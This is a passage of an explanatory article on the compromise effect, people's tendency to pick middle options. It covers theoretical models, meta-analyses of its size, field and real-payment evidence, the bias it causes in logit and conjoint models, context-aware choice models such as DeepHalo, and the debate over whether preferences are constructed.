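For the options (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), this favors the middle. When only (2, 2) and (1, 3) are available, (2, 2) wins by 0.13, and adding (3, 1) increases its lead to 0.20. But the basic formula cannot produce the effect in the strict form that Roe and colleagues test, where the three options tie in every pair. The two scores in any pair add up to 2, so tied options score 1 each. If all three pairs tie, as they do for (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), every option has a total of 2 in the full set and none gains from being in the middle.

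Other explanations focus on the difficulty of weighing one attribute against another. Some economists assume that choices become more random as the trade-off between two options grows, which makes the two extremes the hardest pair to compare. But randomness alone can't explain why the middle Minolta camera got 57 percent, because it would push each of the three shares toward a third.

People may choose the middle option out of caution, since, as Simonson pointed out, it limits the largest mistake they can make. Suppose someone is choosing among options that score (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) on two attributes, and fears that only one attribute will matter but doesn't know which. Choosing an extreme could leave them two points worse off than the best option, while choosing the middle could leave them only one point worse off. If the choice is just between (0, 2) and (1, 1), the largest possible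 mistake is one point either way. Caution therefore favors the middle only when both extremes are present.

Choosing the middle option doesn't appear to be a way to save effort. Students who thought aloud tended to say more when they chose it. Simonson and Tversky also argue that comparing options with each other takes more work than valuing each separately, so they attribute context effects to people trying to find the best option.

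People could also simplify the choice by considering only how the options rank on each attribute. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, from October 2026, proves that the middle option cannot be the most chosen in one natural model of this kind. With three options, each gets three points for ranking first on an attribute, two for second and one for third. The points for each attribute are multiplied by the attention that attribute receives, and an option's probability of being chosen is proportional to its total.

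Let a and b be the attention given to the two attributes. The extremes score 3a + b and a + 3b, and the middle option scores 2a + 2b. The middle option's score is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

The model does allow a weaker effect, in which the middle option gains on one extreme but never on both. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, adding the third option raises the middle option's share relative to the first extreme from 44 to 46 percent but lowers its share relative to the other from 56 to 55 percent. The paper suggests that a concave function of the ranks could produce the full effect. Square roots would work if people gave the attributes equal attention, since the middle option would score 2√2, or 2.83, and each extreme √3 + 1, or 2.73.

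The economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz model the choice as a bargain between two motives within one person that rank the options differently. The bargain starts at the top of both rankings and moves down one step at a time until an option has appeared in both. With three options, this is the middle one, because it is second in both rankings.

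## How large the effect is and what it means for measuring preferences

In Simonson's first experiments, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points larger on average when it was the middle option, but these experiments used only students and a few products. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) combined 83 comparisons of choice sets from 13 studies. On average, options gained both relative and absolute share when they became the middle option. The effect did not differ significantly between undergraduates and other participants, and it did not seem to depend on the distance between the middle option and the extremes.

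The same three researchers later analyzed 142 experimental observations in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016). People chose middle options significantly more often than other options, but the strength of the effect varied with experimental design, by up to three times the average. Extremeness aversion was less likely when people had to trade price against quality, when the products were not durable, and when researchers compared a pair with a trio. It was more likely when the options differed on more attributes, when the attributes were not numerical, when the added option was of higher quality, and when people bought the products for use rather than pleasure. The Minolta study had two features linked to less extremeness aversion, a price-quality tradeoff and a comparison of a pair with a trio, and two linked to more, a durable product and an added option of higher quality.

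Researchers measure the effect as the change in the middle option's absolute share, the change in its relative share, or only the proportion of people who choose it from a set of three. The meta-analysis found that these measures can differ greatly and can lead to opposite conclusions about what strengthens the effect.

The mid-range Sony cassette player drew 55 percent of choices when the Emerson was its only rival and 48 percent when the top Sony was also available. Its absolute share fell by seven points, but its relative share against the Emerson rose by 29 points. The middle Minolta camera gained seven points in absolute share and 22 points in relative share.

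The evidence is most consistent for relative share. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that the attraction, similarity and compromise effects all robustly influenced it. Gains in absolute share depend more on the design. Neumann and colleagues found them more likely in comparisons between two trios than when researchers added an option to a pair. This makes sense because an added option usually takes some buyers from the new middle option. Neumann and colleagues also conclude that some compromise effects violate regularity, particularly for durable products. Regularity means that adding an option cannot raise an existing option's absolute share, so only the experiments that added an option can show a violation.

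Shops often offer more than three options. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies, with 9,671 participants in total, in which people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. Suppose a wine list has one bottle at $20, one at $40 and one at $80. The $80 bottle seems extreme. On a list with three bottles at about each price, it seems less extreme because two others cost about the same. The effect appeared in both hypothetical and real choices, although some large sets weakened it. People who buy the $80 bottle from the longer list may therefore still be avoiding what seems extreme to them.

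### When people spend their own money

Most participants in these experiments didn't have to buy what they chose. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 134 tests of the compromise effect in leading marketing journals. At least some participants paid for and received the product they chose in only 17 of them. Only 22 gave people the option of buying nothing, and only two took place in a natural shopping environment.

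Lang cites experiments in which the compromise effect was weaker when people could decline to buy and when they knew more about the product. The effect was also weaker with real payment than with hypothetical choices in two articles, but there was no clear difference in a third.

The effect also appears when people spend real money, though. *Experimental evidence of context-dependent preferences in risk-free settings* found it in binding laboratory purchases. The marketing researcher Holger Müller also found it when experienced consumers chose among real brands and had to buy what they chose, but could also buy nothing. The middle option's relative share rose significantly overall. The effect was strong among people who looked for quality but weak and not statistically significant among price-conscious people. This fits the polarization that Simonson and Tversky found, since people who care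 mainly about price have less reason to avoid the lowest quality.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lang describes a field experiment in which researchers changed the offers that an online content provider showed its customers, and found both the compromise and attraction effects. In a specialty restaurant, options that became the middle choice after the menu changed gained an average of five percent in market share. This gain is much smaller than those in Simonson's experiments, but the menu was very large and customers could order something familiar.

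Lang rates the practical relevance of the compromise effect as high. A single significant result under each of several realistic conditions is enough for this rating, so the rating shows that the effect can occur in real markets but not how large it usually is there.

The best-known doubts about context effects concern the attraction effect. In 2014, two groups of researchers found that the effect appeared mainly when numbers described the options, and much less when people saw pictures or verbal descriptions. Critics replied that the decoys in some of these experiments were either hard to recognize as inferior or so undesirable that nobody would consider them.

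These failed replications of the attraction effect are not evidence against the compromise effect, which doesn't require an inferior option. The two effects may respond in opposite ways to the same change. Numbers seemed to help the attraction effect, but *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* found that extremeness aversion was more likely when the attributes were not numeric. According to Lang, real payment also strengthened the attraction effect in one article.

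### What goes wrong when a model ignores the choice set

Suppose a camera shop fits a multinomial logit model, which assumes IIA, to the even split between the two cheaper Minolta cameras. The model gives both cameras the same value. When the shop adds the $469.99 camera, the model has to divide the remaining buyers equally between the other two, whatever share it predicts for the new one. Even if the shop correctly guesses that 21 percent will buy the top camera, it will expect 39.5 percent to buy each of the others. In the experiment, 57 percent chose the middle camera and 22 percent chose the cheapest, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. If the shop stocked for 1,000 buyers based on its forecast, it would be short 175 of the middle cameras and have 175 of the cheapest left over.

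Fitting the model to the set of three instead would make it predict that, when only the two cheaper cameras are offered, 72 percent of people choose the better one. In fact, people split evenly. That even split suggests that the better camera's extra quality is worth its extra $70 to a typical buyer, while choices from the set of three suggest that it is worth more.

The same problem affects conjoint analysis, in which market researchers use repeated choices among products to estimate how much people value each attribute. Researchers vary the products from one choice to the next, which averages over different contexts but doesn't remove the influence of context. A product with the lowest price in the study can never be the middle option on price, while one with a medium price often is. Medium levels of an attribute could therefore seem more attractive than they would be in a market where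 they were extreme.

An average across choice sets can also be wrong for every one of them. Simonson's 24-function calculator had a relative share of 61 percent against the 32-function one when it was the middle option, and 47 percent when it was at the edge. The average, 54 percent, is seven points off in both cases, and in the second it wrongly implies that the 24-function calculator was the more popular of the two.

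The compromise effect could also influence surveys that ask people to choose among several proposals. If a town asks residents to choose among three budgets for a park, support for the middle one may depend on how large the largest one is. Most of the experiments used consumer products, so it's hard to say how strong the effect would be in such a survey. The town could test this by showing different ranges of budgets to two randomly chosen groups and comparing the relative support for the budgets that both groups saw.

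Pairwise comparisons avoid the compromise effect because neither option in a pair is in the middle. But a ranking based on them may not predict choices from larger sets. If three options tie in every pair, they will rank equally, yet people may choose the middle one much more often when all three are available. Earlier pairs can also influence choices in later ones, as Simonson and Tversky's experiment with cash and coupons showed.

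Preferences are also harder to infer from choices when a seller decides which options people see. Sales of the Williams-Sonoma bread-maker almost doubled after the company added a more expensive model, but customers' tastes may not have changed. This is an anecdote without a comparison group, and Simonson and Tversky attributed the increase to contrast with a poor deal, not to the compromise effect. Still, it shows how a seller might steer choices by adding a product that few people buy. Estimates of customers' preferences based on the sales records would then partly reflect the seller's strategy.

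### Including the choice set in the model

One remedy is to make an option's value depend on the other options. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan did this with several models, including the concave and loss-aversion models. In two applications, their models fitted and predicted choices better than value maximization, including a version that corrected for possible errors in measuring people's tastes. These models add little complexity, but researchers have to decide in advance how context affects choice.

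Machine learning models can instead learn from data how the other available options affect a choice. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) proposes two designs. One scores an option against each rival separately and averages the results. The other summarizes the whole set, then scores the option using that summary. Either can represent someone who prefers a to b when c is available, but b to a when d is available instead.

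Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, divide the value of option j in set S into a series of parts:

u(j, S) = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …

The first part is a baseline value. The second adds the influence of each rival k, the third adds the extra influence of each pair of rivals k and l, and later parts cover larger groups. A compromise effect means that the pair's extra influence, v(j; k, l), is positive when k and l are extremes on either side of j.

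The number of parts grows quickly with the number of products. With 20 products, there are 20 baseline values, 380 influences of single rivals and 3,420 influences of pairs. Including every possible group brings the total to more than 10 million. DeepHalo, a neural network, calculates these influences from the products' features instead of learning each one separately, and researchers can limit how many products interact at once. Learning complex interactions can still take a lot of data. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues generated 1.24 million choices, 80 for every possible set of 15 options out of 20.

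They also tested the model on 81,086 records of travel in London and 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, calculated from the reported scores on test data.

| Data | Multinomial logit | A flexible model that ignores context | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| London travel | 42% | 51% | 53% |
| Expedia hotels | 7.2% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

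DeepHalo predicted best, but much of its improvement over multinomial logit came from greater flexibility rather than from accounting for context. The flexible model that ignores context achieved about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement in score on the London travel data and about half on the hotel data. The rest may not reflect the compromise effect, which Zhang and colleagues did not test separately on these data. On a smaller dataset of shopping trips in San Francisco, a version of DeepHalo limited to the influence of single rivals and pairs fitted almost as well as one that included larger groups, so a model may not need millions of parts to capture most of what matters.

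### Asking for a price instead of a choice

Another possible remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for each option. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences…* reports 22 studies in which context generally had less influence on these prices than on choices. The studies tested the attraction effect, the timing of rewards, and gains and losses, but not the compromise effect, so we don't know whether asking for prices would weaken it too.

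The proposed explanation is that people who have to name a price think about what similar things cost elsewhere, so the other options in front of them matter less. This should help only if at least one attribute is closely related to market prices. The researchers tested this with apartments that had the same numbers but different labels. Some people saw one number labeled as months since the last renovation, which is closely related to rent, while others saw it labeled as minutes to the nearest supermarket, which is not. The other attribute was always the commute.

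The table shows the percentage of people who favored the target, the option the decoy was meant to help, over its original rival. When people named prices, they counted as favoring the target if they would pay more for it than for the rival.

| Options | Method | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Choice | 33% | 63% |
| Restaurants | Price | 2% | 6% |
| Apartments, renovation | Choice | 19% | 43% |
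| Apartments, renovation | Price | 44% | 39% |
| Apartments, supermarket | Choice | 49% | 65% |
| Apartments, supermarket | Price | 48% | 57% |

The restaurant result is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost everyone would pay more for the rival, which had five stars instead of four, so the decoy could have changed the prices people gave without changing which option they priced higher. The renovation result is more convincing because people were fairly evenly divided between the options. In the supermarket version, the decoy affected prices and choices similarly, as the theory predicts, but its effect on prices was only marginally significant.

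Context may affect the prices people would pay less than it affects their choices, partly because prices and choices measure different things. Without a decoy, 33 percent of people chose the four-star restaurant, which was ten minutes closer than the alternative, but only 2 percent would pay more for it than for the other. Switching from choices to prices made about as much difference as adding the decoy did.

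In a later experiment, British participants imagined moving to an American city and learned that the average monthly rent there was either $1.50 or $3 per square foot. The median amount they would pay for a 475-square-foot apartment was $712.50 in the first case and $1,425 in the second, exactly the average rent for that size in each case. Many participants seem to have worked out what the apartment should cost rather than how much they wanted it.

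### Is there a preference without a context?

Remedies like these could recover stable preferences that the choice set distorts, but there may be nothing to recover if people construct their preferences while choosing. Simonson's early work supported the idea that preferences are constructed, but in 2008 he argued that researchers may have overstated the role of construction because some preference reversals are so easy to produce. Neumann and colleagues describe his argument as the start of a debate about how far such experiments apply outside the laboratory.

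Zhang and colleagues explain that choice data cannot determine the parts of their formula without further assumptions. In the set of two cameras, for example, the data show only the difference between the cameras' total values. That difference includes any influence the cameras have on each other, which is possible even though a pair has no middle option.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes a 2017 article in which Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood proposed that people avoid extremes partly out of habit. The article drew on an experiment in which nearly 200 people aged 18 to 90 chose among baseball tickets, ice creams and binoculars. Young adults chose the middle option 41 percent of the time, compared with nearly 61 percent for older people. In another study, children aged seven to eight chose it in an average of two out of four tests, and children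 a year older chose it in 2.5. Earlier research on twins suggested that the tendency may be partly inherited. People who prefer moderation in general also tended to choose the middle option.

These results suggest that some people are more drawn to the middle than others, but other explanations are possible. The article's summary mentions only how often people chose the middle option from sets of three. Older people might have preferred the middle products themselves, for example because they wanted less fat in their ice cream. A stronger test would change which product is in the middle and check whether the same people still choose the middle option across different kinds of products.

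If the habit of avoiding extremes is real, a person can have both constructed and stable preferences. Someone could have no fixed ranking of cameras but a lasting tendency to avoid extremes, and researchers could estimate that tendency along with the person's tastes. This would help them predict choices, but not determine whether the person endorses the habit. Simonson, Sela and Sood suggest that people may be unaware of the habit, and that in some cultures they might see it as a weakness and feel uncomfortable following it once they noticed it.
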